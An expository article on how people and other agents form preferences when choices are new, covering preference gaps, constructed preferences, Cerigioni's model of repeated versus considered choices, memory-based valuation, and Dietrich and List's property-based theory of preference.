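# How agents form preferences in novel situations

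## What it is to have no preference between two things

Preference formation is the process by which a person or other agent comes to rank one thing above another. Decision theorists, who study rational choice formally, have tended to start with an agent who already ranks all the available options. People often have no such ranking. For example, a patient may have to choose between two treatments she had not heard of a week ago, or a worker may get a job offer from a city she has never visited. People in these situations still choose, and afterwards they can usually name the option they preferred. Some of that preference may have followed from what they already valued, remembered or preferred, and they may have made some of it up on the spot. Psychologists, economists and philosophers disagree about how much comes from each source.

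In these fields, a preference is usually understood as an agent's comparative evaluation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* distinguishes it from the objective claim that X is better than Y, and from attitudes such as desire, which need only one object. "Preference" here means preference all things considered. Someone may favour one flat for its light and another for its rent, and her preference between the flats is how she ranks them after taking both into account. Indifference is the judgement that two options are equally good. It is as definite as a preference, although in ordinary speech "I'm indifferent" often means "I don't know".

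The notation *x* ≻ *y* means that an agent prefers *x* to *y*, and *x* ∼ *y* means that she is indifferent between them. Her preferences are complete if, for every pair of options, *x* ≻ *y*, *y* ≻ *x* or *x* ∼ *y*. They are transitive if, whenever she prefers *x* to *y* and considers *y* at least as good as *z*, she also prefers *x* to *z*. When both conditions hold for a finite set of options, a utility function *u* can represent her ranking by giving each option a number so that *u*(*x*) > *u*(*y*) exactly when *x* ≻ *y*. The numbers record only the order, so 3, 2 and 1 work as well as 900, 2 and 1. Choosing then amounts to finding the option with the largest number. If completeness fails, no such function exists, because for any two numbers, either one is larger or they are equal. Some theorists use a set of utility functions instead.

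Completeness is a strong assumption, and everyday choice seldom requires it. Someone who knows which of five objects she likes best can choose it without ranking the other four. *Best Complete Approximations of Preference Relations* (2023) associates transitivity with rationality and completeness with decisiveness. On that reading, an indecisive person, or a committee whose members disagree, may leave some pairs unranked and still be perfectly rational.

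### Indifference and the preference gap

Someone with a preference gap between two options neither prefers one nor is indifferent between them. An onlooker will have trouble telling a gap from indifference, because the person shrugs in either case. The two can be told apart when one option gets slightly better.

A shopper choosing between two jars of the same coffee at the same price is indifferent, and if one jar becomes ten pence cheaper, she takes that one. *The Argument From Small Improvement is a Red Herring* (Raleigh, 2023) examines a different case, from the philosopher Ruth Chang. A student must choose between a career as a corporate lawyer and one as a philosopher, and neither strikes her as better. If the lawyer's salary rises by $1,000, she prefers the better-paid legal career to the original one. But she is still torn between law and philosophy, and it would be odd if so small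 a sum had settled the matter.

If she had been indifferent between the legal career (*a*) and the philosophical career (*b*), then, since she prefers the improved legal career (*a*⁺) to *a*, transitivity would require her to prefer *a*⁺ to *b*. In numbers, if *a* and *b* both scored 50, *a*⁺ would score a little over 50, which is more than *b*. But she does not prefer *a*⁺ to *b*, so she was not indifferent between *a* and *b*. Since she preferred neither of them to the other, she had a gap. Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2024), in *Small amendment arguments*, trace this reasoning to a 1954 remark by Leonard Savage, a founder of modern decision theory. They also show that the argument works with a small worsening. If she does not prefer philosophy even to a slightly less successful legal career, transitivity again rules out indifference.

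A simpler explanation is that she cannot detect small differences. Nobody can taste a single grain of sugar in a cup of coffee. If each cup in a series has one more grain than the last, a drinker may find neighbouring cups equally good but clearly prefer the unsweetened cup to the one with 999 grains. Theorists can model such a person with a utility function *u* and a threshold δ, as someone who prefers *x* to *y* only when *u*(*x*) − *u*(*y*) exceeds δ. A threshold could also explain the student's case if philosophy lay about halfway between the two legal careers and she could detect neither half-step. A second raise would test this explanation. If she prefers each salary to the one before it, the best and worst of the three legal careers are more than 2δ apart, so philosophy cannot be within δ of both. If she is still torn between philosophy and each of the three, she violates one of the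 conditions that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists for threshold models, and a gap in her preferences becomes the more natural explanation.

Raleigh objects that the small-improvement argument works equally well in reverse. Someone who insists on completeness can take the same facts about the student, conclude that she is indifferent between law and philosophy after all, and give up transitivity instead. This reasoning is logically correct, so the case alone cannot show that a rational agent may have gaps. Other philosophers would not grant the facts. Donald Regan held that a fully rational chooser would report only uncertainty about which career is better, and Espinoza (2008), in *The small improvement argument*, argues that vagueness in "better than" could produce the same pattern. This dispute matters less to how people form preferences than one might expect, because a student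 who is uncertain, or whose standards are vague, lacks a ready answer just as much as a student with a gap, and none of them has found the two careers to be exactly equal.

Besides sweetening an option, another way to look for a gap in someone's preferences is to see whether she will pay a small price to postpone the decision. If she will, Danan and Ziegelmeyer, whose 2006 proposal appears in *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018), count the two options as incomparable for her. If she were indifferent and expected to stay so, she would gain nothing by waiting.

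### Ways in which a choice can be new

Unfamiliar things are a common source of gaps, but a person can also have a gap between familiar things. The student may know both professions from her own parents and still be torn. And some new options fit into an existing ranking at once, as when the shop starts selling the usual coffee in a larger jar at the same price. When unfamiliarity does cause a gap, what the person lacks depends on how the thing is unfamiliar.

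The psychologist Daniel Berlyne distinguished relative from absolute novelty, a contrast that Barto, Mirolli and Baldassarre (2013), in *Novelty or Surprise?*, take up. Something is relatively novel when its features are familiar and only their combination is new. It is absolutely novel when at least one feature is something the observer has never met. Chocolate with chilli in it is relatively novel to someone who has eaten both; to someone who has never eaten anything hot, the burn is absolutely novel. (Surprise is a separate matter, because it needs an expectation that events violate. A power cut is surprising and entirely familiar.)

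Berlyne thought that any new stimulus must resemble things an adult already knows. The tallest man an adult has ever seen, for example, still fits on the familiar scale of height. Reichardt, Polner and Simor (2020), in *Novelty Manipulations, Memory Performance, and Predictive Coding*, infer that perhaps only young children experience absolute novelty. Barto and colleagues leave more room for it, since an observation might fit none of the observer's categories. Even if Berlyne is right, placing new things on a familiar scale lets a person rank them by preference only if the person already wants things to be higher or lower on that scale.

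Berlyne was also writing about things people perceive, whereas a chooser has to deal with things that have not happened yet. She cannot imagine some of them. A woman deaf from birth who is considering a cochlear implant can read everything about the device and still not know what hearing will be like for her. The chooser has not thought of other possibilities. A tenant compares two flats by rent, noise and distance from work without considering that one of the landlords may sell the building, though she could easily imagine it if somebody mentioned it.

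### Retrieving, deriving and inventing a preference

The simplest way to arrive at a preference is retrieval, in which a person draws on a preference or past choice stored in memory, as when she orders her usual coffee. In derivation, she forms a new preference that follows from values, memories or preferences she already has. If two unfamiliar coffees seem to differ only in price and she likes to save money, she can work out which she prefers, and so could anyone who knew what she cared about. In invention, she forms a new preference that her existing values, memories and preferences do not determine. If a student's values do not determine a preference between law and philosophy and she comes to prefer law anyway, she has invented that preference, and she could have come to prefer philosophy with exactly the same values.

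The Stanford Encyclopedia entry distinguishes gaps in a person's preferences that have exactly one resolution from gaps that have several, which is close to the distinction between deriving a preference and inventing one. If there is only one resolution, the person can reach it by introspection or inference, and the gap was in a sense only apparent. If there are several, her eventual ranking is undetermined. The entry also allows for gaps that she cannot resolve at all. For example, she may find no common basis for comparing the destruction of the pyramids at Giza with the extinction of the giant panda.

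How far a person can derive a preference depends on what she brings to the choice. Many authors suppose that she has partial preferences, about rent, light and so on, which determine her overall ranking once she combines them with the right weights. The philosopher Robert Nozick denied that reasons come with weights attached. He thought that we assign the weights partly by deciding: "The process not only weighs reasons, it (also) weights them." If that is correct, much of what looks like derivation is partly invention, because the person sets some of the weights as she decides.

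### What psychologists mean by "constructed"

Economists long had little use for such distinctions because they took preferences as given, fixed before anyone entered a market or answered a question. In *The Rationality of Preference Construction (and the Irrationality of Rational Choice)*, Hill (2008) quotes a description of that axiom as "as old as liberal political philosophy itself". Psychologists learned about the economic theory of choice largely from Ward Edwards's 1954 review, and then began to test it. Over the next decades, they found that the ranking a person gives can depend on how the experimenter asks for it. The best-known cases are preference reversals, in which people choose one gamble but put a higher price on the other.

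In 1990 the psychologist Amos Tversky and the economist Richard Thaler used an old joke about three baseball umpires to illustrate three views of preferences. The first umpire calls the pitches as he sees them. On the matching view, people have values much as they have a body temperature, and report them as best they can, possibly with bias. The second umpire calls them as they are, and on that view people know their preferences directly, the way they know the multiplication table. The third says the pitches "ain't nothing till I call them". On that view, people often construct their values when somebody asks, and Tversky and Thaler thought the research they had reviewed fitted this view best.

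*The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) opened with the same joke and developed the third umpire's position. Slovic applied it to options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as jobs, homes and surgical treatments. In his account, people construct preferences about such things on the spot rather than reading them off a "master list". They may, for instance, rely on the most prominent attribute or discard differences that seem inessential.

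The word "constructed" has since taken on many meanings. Raleigh reports that McGraw, Warren and Van Boven collected thirty definitions and measures of preference construction. In *Values and preferences* (2011), Warren, McGraw and Van Boven distinguish the claim that preferences are sensitive to context from the claim that a person calculates her preference while judging or choosing. They contend that many preferences are constructed in the second sense, and that it is more useful to ask to what degree they are, which varies with the person's goals, cognitive limits and experience.

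Calculating an answer leaves open whether there was one beforehand. Someone who multiplies 37 by 48 has to work out the product, but it was 1,776 all along. The weak claim about construction is that preferences are like this, and people compute them when they need them. Derivation is consistent with the weak claim. The strong claim is that there was no answer before the question, so people invent one. Slovic quotes the psychologist David Krantz, who took a position of this kind. Krantz suggested that perhaps "there exists nothing to be maximized" because people pursue many incommensurable goals and may order their options only partially. Decision theorists call the missing comparisons in such an ordering preference gaps.

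Simon and colleagues (2008) collect similar slogans, including that preferences are more like the product of architecture than of archaeology. Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic introduced that comparison in 1993 to make a milder point about surveys that put a money value on environmental goods. They advised survey designers to help respondents build a defensible valuation, since respondents probably had no finished one to uncover.

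Sensitivity to context does not by itself establish the strong claim. A person whose answers shift with the wording of a question may have no preference, or she may have one that some wordings distort. The marketing scholar Itamar Simonson makes a similar argument for what he calls inherent preferences. In *The Synthesis of Preference*, Kivetz, Netzer and Schrift summarise him as arguing that many demonstrations of preference construction could stem from the experimenters' methods combined with people's difficulty in evaluating absolute values.

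## Repeating a known answer and working out a new one

Someone who orders her usual coffee already knows what she wants. In 1991 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff described two extreme views of how often people are in that position. On the first, which he called the philosophy of articulated values, people have clear opinions on most matters, and a researcher only has to ask properly to learn them. On the second, the philosophy of basic values, people have settled opinions only on the most familiar matters. When a specific question comes up about anything else, they have to work out an answer from general values, such as wanting to stay healthy or to treat others fairly. Fischhoff also allowed for positions in between, on which people have stable views that cover part of a question.

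The view a researcher takes depends partly on her discipline. Burrows and Brown (1991), in *Eliciting Values In Health Services Research*, compared the assumptions of experimental cognitive psychology, survey research, decision analysis and economics, and concluded that these assumptions lead to very different study designs and often to different findings. A researcher who wrongly assumes articulated values will read too much into a number the respondent has just made up, while one who wrongly assumes basic values will dismiss an answer the respondent settled on years before.

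Fischhoff expected people to have a ready answer when a topic is familiar, matters to them personally, and arouses little controversy, and when others discuss it openly. A ready answer is also more likely if the options have few consequences, and if those consequences are certain, similar in kind, and ones the person has experienced before. Conflicting roles make a ready answer less likely. For example, a nurse may favour higher hospital spending as an employee and lower spending as a taxpayer.

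He opened with two questions from real surveys. One asked people whether they were very happy, pretty happy or not too happy. The other asked them to recall the last time in the past month that they had tired easily, and to say how much they would have paid to avoid it. Most people have answered some version of the first question many times, but hardly anyone has put a price on an episode of tiredness. A respondent who names a figure has probably just worked it out.

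In *Knowing What You Want* (1980), Fischhoff, Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein described the belief in well-defined opinions as "an article of faith" among people who study values and choice. *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values* (Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic, 2006) argues against this belief. It argues that people cannot know what they want in every possible situation, and that when they construct a preference they look for cues in their surroundings, which may be helpful, indifferent or manipulative. Arithmetic supports the first claim, since a hundred options make 4,950 pairs and nobody has thought about each pair in advance.

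Fischhoff's conditions indicate when a person is likely to have a settled view, but they do not explain why she sometimes relies on memory and sometimes thinks afresh. She may also repeat a choice without having a settled view, like a shopper who picked a brand of rice in a hurry and has bought it ever since.

### A rule for when to repeat

Francesco Cerigioni's *Dual Decision Processes* (2019) proposes an exact rule for when people repeat past choices. In the model, an agent faces one decision problem per period. The problem in period *t* has a menu *A*ₜ, the set of options she can choose from, and an environment *e*ₜ, which is whatever she uses to judge whether she has been in this situation before. The environment could be the menu itself, the attributes of the options, or something irrelevant to their merits, such as how a shop arranges its shelves.

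A similarity function σ assigns every pair of environments a number from 0 to 1, and the agent has a similarity threshold α in the same range. In period *t* she looks for an earlier period *s* where σ(*e*ₜ, *e*ₛ) is greater than α and the option she chose then is on the menu again. If she finds one, she repeats that choice; otherwise, she takes the option on the menu that she most prefers. Cerigioni calls repeated choices automatic and the others conscious.

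Her threshold reflects how much effort thinking takes. The more effort it takes, the lower her threshold, and the more situations she treats as familiar. Cerigioni assumes that people in the same society largely agree about how similar situations are but differ in their thresholds. Two friends may agree that an Italian restaurant is more like a French one than a Chinese one, but only one of them may find the Italian and French restaurants similar enough to order the same thing in both.

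Cerigioni illustrates the rule with ten options, numbered so that the agent likes option 1 best and option 10 least. Her threshold is 0.55. The environment is the menu, and the similarity of two menus is the number of options they share divided by the number of different options on the two together:

σ(*A*, *B*) = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

| Period | Menu | Most similar earlier menu | How she chooses | Choice |
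|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 4, 5, 6 | none | by preference | 3 |
| 2 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | period 1 (0.67) | repeats | 3 |
| 3 | 1, 3, 4, 7 | period 2 (0.43) | by preference | 1 |
| 4 | 2, 4, 7 | period 3 (0.40) | by preference | 2 |
| 5 | 1, 3, 6 | period 2 (0.50) | by preference | 1 |
| 6 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | period 2 (0.67) | repeats | 1 |
| 7 | 2, 4, 8 | period 4 (0.50) | by preference | 2 |
| 8 | 2, 4, 8, 9, 10 | period 7 (0.60) | repeats | 2 |

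In period 1 she has no past to draw on, so she consults her preferences and takes option 3. The menu in period 2 adds options 1 and 2 to the original four. The two menus share four of six options, a similarity of 0.67, so she takes option 3 again. She likes options 1 and 2 better but does not evaluate them.

A new option is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary to make her think. In period 2, she doesn't think even though two options are new. In periods 4 and 5, she has seen every option before, but the menus differ enough from earlier ones that she consults her preferences anyway. Whether she thinks depends on how closely the whole situation resembles an earlier one and on whether she can still get what she chose then. If a café drops her usual dish, she has to think even if nothing else has changed.

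In period 6, the rule as stated allows the agent to repeat either option 1 or option 3, which the table doesn't make clear. The menu is similar enough to those of both period 2 (0.67), when she chose option 3, and period 3 (0.60), when she chose option 1. Cerigioni has her repeat option 1. An agent who always copied her choice from the most similar occasion would take option 3, while one who used memory to form a shortlist of past choices and then picked her favourite would take option 1. Cerigioni deliberately leaves this open so that the results hold for all such versions of the rule.

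Repeated choices also count as precedents for later ones, so slow change may never prompt her to think again. Suppose a café lists ten dishes and replaces one every month, always keeping her usual. Each menu and the previous month's share nine of the eleven dishes that appear on either, so their similarity is always 0.82. After nine months her usual is the only dish left from the original menu, and the similarity between the first menu and the latest is about 0.05. Yet she has still not looked at any new dish, because each month's similarity was above her threshold of 0.55. Cerigioni compares this to the proverbial frog in slowly heating water.

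Cerigioni also uses the model to explain why shops tend to raise prices when their costs rise but not to cut them when costs fall, a pattern that the economist Sam Peltzman documented in about two thirds of markets. After a price rise, shoppers can no longer afford their old basket and have to choose again. After a small price cut, they can still afford it and the shop looks much the same, so many repeat their last purchase and the firm gains few customers. A big enough cut would get their attention, and Peltzman did find the pattern weaker where costs changed a lot. Other economists explain the pattern by how hard shoppers search for low prices, so the pattern supports the model only indirectly.

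### Telling repeated choices from considered ones

In period 2 of the table, the agent chooses option 3 when option 1 is available, and in period 3 she chooses option 1 when option 3 is available. Economists usually infer people's preferences from their choices, but an onlooker who sees only these menus and choices would infer contradictory preferences. Cerigioni shows how an onlooker who knows the similarity function, but neither the agent's preferences nor her threshold, can work out which choices to trust as evidence of what she prefers.

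The easiest cases are those in which she chooses something for the first time, since she cannot be repeating herself. That makes periods 1, 3 and 4 conscious. To get further, Cerigioni defines two measures of how familiar a period is:

- *f*(*t*) is the highest similarity between period *t* and any earlier period whose choice is on the menu in period *t*.
- *f*(*t* | *a*ₜ) is the same, but counts only earlier periods in which she chose what she chose in period *t*.

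If she chose consciously in some period *s*, then *f*(*s*) cannot be above her threshold, because otherwise she would have repeated an earlier choice. If *f*(*t* | *a*ₜ) in another period *t* is no higher than *f*(*s*), then none of the occasions she could have been copying was similar enough, so she chose consciously in period *t* too.

In period 3 she could have repeated option 3 from period 2, at a similarity of 3/7, but did not. In period 5 she chose option 1, which she had chosen only once before, in period 3, and the similarity between those two periods was 2/5. Since 2/5 is less than 3/7, she was not copying. She also could have repeated option 3 in period 5, at a similarity of 1/2, but did not. The closest precedent for her choice in period 7 was also at 1/2, so that choice was conscious too.

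To identify automatic choices, the onlooker starts with choices that contradict each other. No single ranking could produce the choices in both period 2 and period 3, so the agent must have repeated an earlier choice in at least one of them. Period 2 must be automatic because it is the more familiar of the two (*f* is 2/3, against 3/7). Periods 2 and 6 also contradict each other and are equally familiar, so both are automatic. In period 6 she chose option 1, and the most similar earlier case in which she had chosen it had a similarity of 3/5, so her threshold must be below 3/5. In period 8 she could repeat option 2 at a similarity of exactly 3/5, so that choice was automatic too.

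The onlooker has now sorted all eight choices correctly and knows that the threshold is at least 0.5 and less than 0.6. The conscious choices also show that she ranks option 1 above options 3 to 7, option 3 above options 4 to 6, and option 2 above options 4, 7 and 8. Cerigioni also lists option 1 above option 2, but this does not follow, because the two are on the same menu only in periods 2 and 6, when she was repeating herself.

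With fewer observations, some choices may stay unsorted. The method also assumes that the agent follows the model, which an onlooker can check. Cerigioni proves that a series of choices fits the model, for a given similarity function, exactly when every contradictory set contains at least one choice that the onlooker cannot trace back to a first-time choice in the way just described. If someone's first-time choices contradict one another, the model does not describe her choices, whatever she finds similar.

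It is harder to know which situations the shopper finds similar. Cerigioni shows that a version of the method needs only a partial ranking of similarities, such as knowing that changing one price slightly alters a shop less than changing every price a lot. But an observer who judges similarity by the available options, when the shopper judges it by the layout of the shelves, will group her choices wrongly. Cerigioni leaves open how to find out which features people use.

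The model also does not explain how preferences form. The agent ranks all ten options from the start, including options 8, 9 and 10, which are not on any menu until the last two periods. When she chooses consciously, she picks the available option that ranks highest. So in every period she relies on something she already has, either a past choice or a complete set of preferences. The threshold determines when she starts to evaluate the options, but the model does not explain what she does if she has no preference between them.

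Suppose she had a preference gap between options 1 and 3. In period 3 both are on the menu and she prefers no other option there to either, so the rule no longer determines what she picks. The onlooker also could no longer conclude from a contradiction that she had repeated herself, because she might think hard on two occasions and take option 3 on one and option 1 on the other. Cerigioni describes the complete ranking as a simplification and allows other accounts of conscious choice to replace it, such as scoring each option by how well it did in similar past cases. The test for contradictions would then have to change to suit the new account.

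### Stored averages and values pieced together

Researchers who study how people and animals learn from reward draw a related distinction between ways an agent can estimate how rewarding each option is. In their work, the agent stores each estimate as a number.

One way is to keep a running average. After each experience, the agent moves her estimate part of the way toward the reward she has just received:

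*Q*(*a*) ← *Q*(*a*) + η[*r* − *Q*(*a*)]

Here *Q*(*a*) is the stored value of option *a*, *r* is the latest reward, and η, the learning rate, is a number between 0 and 1. If her stored value for a café's soup is 6, today's bowl was worth 10 and η is 0.1, the new value is 6.4. When an action leads to further choices, as in a maze, she adds the discounted value of the best next step to *r*. This kind of learning takes little memory, because she keeps only one number per option and doesn't need to remember individual lunches. Shohamy and Daw (2015), in *Integrating memories to guide decisions*, associate it with the brain's dopamine system and call it model-free, since the agent needs no model of how one event leads to another.

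*Mixing memory and desire* (Wang, Feng and Bornstein, 2021) describes an alternative in which an agent who has to choose recalls particular past occasions and averages how they turned out. This works after very little experience, when a running average is still unreliable. If the soup's stored value starts at 0 and η is 0.1, one excellent lunch worth 10 raises it only to 1, and five in a row raise it to about 4.1. Someone who remembers the first lunch can estimate 10 straight away. A higher learning rate would speed up the running average, but would also make it swing with every good or bad bowl.

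With plenty of experience, the two methods can be almost impossible to tell apart. A running average multiplies the weight of each past reward by 1 − η with every later experience. If the agent's chance of recalling an occasion shrinks at the same rate, both methods give the same estimates on average. Wang and colleagues describe an experiment that could distinguish them. Participants chose repeatedly between options with changing rewards, and each trial included a new picture of an everyday object. Later, the experimenters showed some of the pictures again as part of a memory test. On their next choice, participants tended to favor the option they had chosen when they first saw the picture if its reward had been good, and to avoid it if the reward had been poor. A picture should have no such effect on a person who has kept only a running average.

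Other evidence of this kind is weaker. Murty and others found that people tended to go back to lotteries that had paid well, but only if they could correctly recall what the lotteries were worth. They may have been consulting those memories as they chose. But Wang and colleagues point out that an unexpectedly good result could have strengthened both the memory and the tendency to choose the lottery, without one causing the other.

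Shohamy and Daw use a simple experiment, called sensory preconditioning, to show how people value something they have never tried, which neither soup lover has yet had to do. Participants first learn that two neutral images, A and B, go together. Then they learn that B leads to money. Finally, they choose between A and an equally familiar image, and they tend to prefer A. They have never received money after seeing A, so a running average of its rewards can't explain their preference. They must have combined two memories, that A goes with B and that B leads to money.

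Shohamy and Daw found evidence that people often combine the memories before they face the choice. Brain-imaging studies of this task suggest that when participants see B rewarded, they also reactivate their memory of A, and the more they do this, the more their later choices favour A. A participant who has already derived a new value for A in this way may only have to recall it in the final phase. Some experiments have found that people choose as quickly in such cases as when there is nothing to combine, so a fast answer is poor evidence that someone is repeating an old preference.

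In other experiments, people seem to work out the value at the moment of choice. In one study, participants did a task with several steps, passing through different kinds of image on the way to a reward. The researchers could detect from brain scans which images people were anticipating as they chose, and those who anticipated the path ahead more strongly made more use of what they had learned on other trials. Working out the value while choosing takes time, but it lets people respond to changed circumstances. A man who hears that his usual bakery has closed can stop walking there at once. If he relied on a running average, the walk would keep most of its value until he had found the door locked several times.

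Precomputing also has limits. People can combine memories in advance when the experiences overlap, as they do when B appears in both parts of the experiment, but they cannot prepare for every combination. In Shohamy and Daw's example, someone who has never come across tea jelly has no average to consult and almost certainly has not worked out its value beforehand. Brain scans indicate that people evaluating it for the first time recall tea and jelly separately.

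A running average summarizes past rewards from the same option, so it cannot help with tea jelly, which the agent has never tried. She could give every untried food the same starting value, but then she would value tea jelly and pea mousse equally, whatever she thought of tea or peas. If she has relevant memories and some way of combining them, she can piece together a separate value for each. Knowing how much she likes tea and jelly separately is not enough, since she may enjoy both and still dislike the taste of tea in something cold and solid.

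## Deriving a preference from the properties of the options

Someone who has never eaten tea jelly could still decide whether she wants it if she already had a view about cold, wobbly, slightly bitter desserts. Tea jelly would then be a new example of a combination of properties she had already ranked.

The same idea has a long history in economics. *A New Approach to Consumer Theory* (Lancaster, 1976; first published in 1966) assumes that goods supply several characteristics in fixed proportions, and that consumers have preferences over the characteristics, not the goods. For example, 200 grams of a cereal contain twice as much fibre and sugar as 100 grams. A shopper who cares only about fibre and sugar, and can rank any two mixtures of them, can rank a new cereal by reading its label. In philosophy, *Decision Theory and Folk Psychology* (Pettit, 1991) discusses how people's preferences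 depend on the properties of their options.

The choice theorists Dietrich and List (2016) point out in *Reason-based choice and context-dependence* that a theory that starts from a ranking of whole options can predict a choice between new options only if someone finds a way to extend the ranking to them. Its explanations are also thin. If you ask a teacher why she didn't become a banker, "I preferred teaching" doesn't tell you much. She might say instead that teaching helps people learn while banking makes money, and that she cares more about helping people learn.

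### Adding up weights

The simplest way to get from properties to a preference is to score each option on each property and add up the scores:

*u*(*x*) = *w*₁*v*₁(*x*) + *w*₂*v*₂(*x*) + … + *w*ₙ*v*ₙ(*x*)

Here *v*ᵢ(*x*) is how well option *x* does on property *i*, and the weight *w*ᵢ is how much that property matters. This is the additive form of what decision analysts call multi-attribute utility theory. If every property is either present or absent, *v*ᵢ(*x*) is 1 or 0, and an option's score is the total weight of the properties it has.

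*A reason-based theory of rational choice* (Dietrich and List, 2013) gives the example of a citizen comparing health care systems. She gives a weight of 2 to a system's being available to everyone and 1 to its being cheap for her. A system with both properties scores 3, one that is only universal scores 2, and one that is only cheap scores 1. Even if she had never considered a universal but expensive system, she could work out that she prefers it to a cheap one that leaves people out. Properties that count against an option get negative weights.

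The formula needs weights, which people can set by a deliberate procedure if they don't already have them. It also assumes that a property contributes the same amount regardless of the option's other properties. The tea jelly case suggests that this is often false.

### Ranking combinations of properties

Dietrich and List (2012), in *Where do preferences come from?*, propose a more general model. It drops the assumption that each property makes a fixed contribution and lets the agent consider different properties on different occasions.

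The model starts with a set of alternatives, such as dinners, and a set of properties that each alternative either has or lacks, such as being vegetarian. At any time the agent considers only some of these properties, which form her set of salient properties, *M*. One car buyer may consider whether a car is cheap, safe and clean, while another considers whether it will impress the neighbours. The set can also change. After having gallstones, someone who used to choose food for its rich taste may consider only whether it is healthy.

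The agent also has a weighing relation, ≥, which ranks combinations of properties. She compares two alternatives by listing the salient properties of each and checking which list ranks higher:

*x* ≿ *y* given *M* exactly when {properties in *M* that *x* has} ≥ {properties in *M* that *y* has}

*x* ≿ *y* means that she considers *x* at least as good as *y*. Her preferences are property-based if a single weighing relation produces them in this way for every set *M* that is psychologically possible for her. Her ranking of the alternatives may then change between occasions even though her weighing relation stays the same.

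Dietrich and List illustrate this with four cakes. One is sweet and healthy, one is only healthy, one is only sweet, and one is neither. The agent may consider both properties, either one, or none.

| Salient properties | Her ranking of the cakes |
|---|---|
| sweet, healthy | sweet and healthy ≻ only healthy ≻ only sweet ≻ neither |
| sweet | sweet and healthy ∼ only sweet ≻ only healthy ∼ neither |
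| healthy | sweet and healthy ∼ only healthy ≻ only sweet ∼ neither |
| none | indifferent between all four |

All four rankings come from one weighing relation:

{sweet, healthy} > {healthy} > {sweet} > { }

When she considers only sweetness, for instance, the two sweet cakes look the same to her, and she prefers both to the two that aren't sweet because {sweet} ranks above the empty combination.

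### When one weighing relation is enough

An onlooker might wonder whether a person's preferences really come from a single weighing relation. Dietrich and List show that two conditions, or axioms, settle the question:

- **Axiom 1.** If two alternatives have the same salient properties, the agent is indifferent between them.
- **Axiom 2.** If more properties become salient, but neither of two alternatives has any of them, her preference between those two stays the same.

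Their first theorem also requires the possible sets of salient properties to be closed under intersection, meaning that whenever *M*₁ and *M*₂ are possible, the set of properties they have in common is possible too. Under this condition, her preferences satisfy both axioms exactly when they are property-based. The cake example meets the condition because she can consider any subset of the two properties.

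Without closure under intersection, someone can satisfy both axioms and still have no consistent view of a property. Dietrich and List prove this with an abstract example, which can be restated with cakes. Suppose a café sells a sweet cake with nuts, a sweet cake with raisins, and a cake with none of these properties. A customer can consider sweetness and nuts, sweetness and raisins, or all three properties, but never sweetness alone.

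- Considering sweetness and nuts, she likes the raisin cake best and is indifferent between the other two.
- Considering sweetness and raisins, she likes the nut cake least and is indifferent between the other two.
- Considering everything, she is indifferent between all three.

When she ignores raisins, the raisin cake counts as merely sweet, and she prefers it to the plain cake. The nut cake also counts as merely sweet when she ignores nuts, but she prefers the plain cake to it. So {sweet} would have to rank both above and below the empty combination.

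If she could consider sweetness alone, the axioms would rule this out. By Axiom 2, she would still prefer the raisin cake to the plain one, since neither contains nuts, and the plain cake to the nut cake, since neither contains raisins. But by Axiom 1, she would be indifferent between the nut and raisin cakes, because both are sweet. Transitive preferences cannot satisfy all three requirements.

Dietrich and List discuss an apparent counterexample to Axiom 2. A diner prefers McDonald's to an organic vegan restaurant, but his preference reverses when he starts to consider whether dinner comes with Bordeaux wine, even though neither restaurant serves wine. They reply that thinking about wine must also have made him consider whether the food is sophisticated, a property that one of the restaurants has. This is plausible, but the same kind of reply could defend the axiom against any counterexample,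 so it needs independent evidence of what the diner was considering.

### A cake she has never seen

Suppose the agent who ranked the original four cakes comes across a beetroot cake that she knows is healthy and not sweet. If she considers only sweetness and health, she can derive her preferences about it from her weighing relation, without tasting it. Its combination is {healthy}, so she places it below the cake that is both sweet and healthy, above the one that is only sweet, and level with the one that is only healthy.

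A cake that is smoky as well as sweet and unhealthy is harder to rank. If smokiness doesn't become salient, she treats it like any other sweet, unhealthy cake. If it does, Axiom 2 preserves her ranking of the four original cakes, none of which is smoky, but the new cake's combination is {sweet, smoky}, which she has never ranked. It could go above the four old combinations, below them, between two neighbours, or level with one of them, and all nine of these positions are consistent with every preference she has had so far. She has a preference gap until she extends the weighing relation.

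Dietrich and List don't explain how she would extend it. They describe forming preferences as coming to focus on certain properties, and mention only in brackets that this also involves "taking on a weighing relation in the first place". They mostly assume complete preferences, but note that an agent who cannot compare two combinations of properties will have incomplete preferences too. That could be why the student is torn between law and philosophy.

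### When properties count separately

The agent could work out much more about smoky cakes if her weighing relation were separable. This means that adding the same properties to two combinations never changes how they rank:

*S*₁ ≥ *S*₂ exactly when *S*₁ ∪ *T* ≥ *S*₂ ∪ *T*

Here *T* is any set of further properties that an alternative could have together with those in *S*₁, and likewise with those in *S*₂.

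Suppose she tastes a smoky cake that is neither sweet nor healthy, and ranks it between the cake that is only healthy and the one that is only sweet. Three properties make eight combinations, which form 28 pairs. She has now ranked five of the combinations, which settles ten pairs and leaves 18 open. If her weighing relation is separable and transitive, she can work out 17 of those. For example, since she ranks {smoky} above {sweet}, she must also rank {healthy, smoky} above {healthy, sweet}. She can't work out how {healthy} compares with {sweet, smoky}.

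Any weighing relation that comes from adding up weights is separable, and with weights she could settle the last pair as well. But her preferences so far don't determine the weights. Weights of 2 for health, 1.5 for smokiness and 1 for sweetness reproduce every ranking she has made, and {sweet, smoky} beats {healthy} by 2.5 to 2. If the weight for health is 10 instead, the rankings are the same, but {healthy} wins. She could also use a checklist, comparing cakes on health first and on other properties only to break ties, and she would then choose the healthy one. Dietrich and List treat checklists as a special kind of weighing relation. Her rankings fit both a checklist and several sets of weights, so she can't tell from them which to use for the last pair.

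Dietrich and List's second theorem states when preferences come from a separable weighing relation. It replaces Axiom 2 with a stronger axiom, under which a newly salient property doesn't change the preference between two alternatives if both have it, as well as if both lack it. The theorem also requires that every subset of a possible set of salient properties be possible. Dietrich and List don't defend the stronger axiom in general, because the effect of one property may depend on which others are salient.

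The taste of tea may improve hot water but spoil jelly. Holism is the philosophical view that reasons can interact in this way. If holism is true of a person's tastes, she cannot work out how she would rank a new combination from how she ranks its parts.

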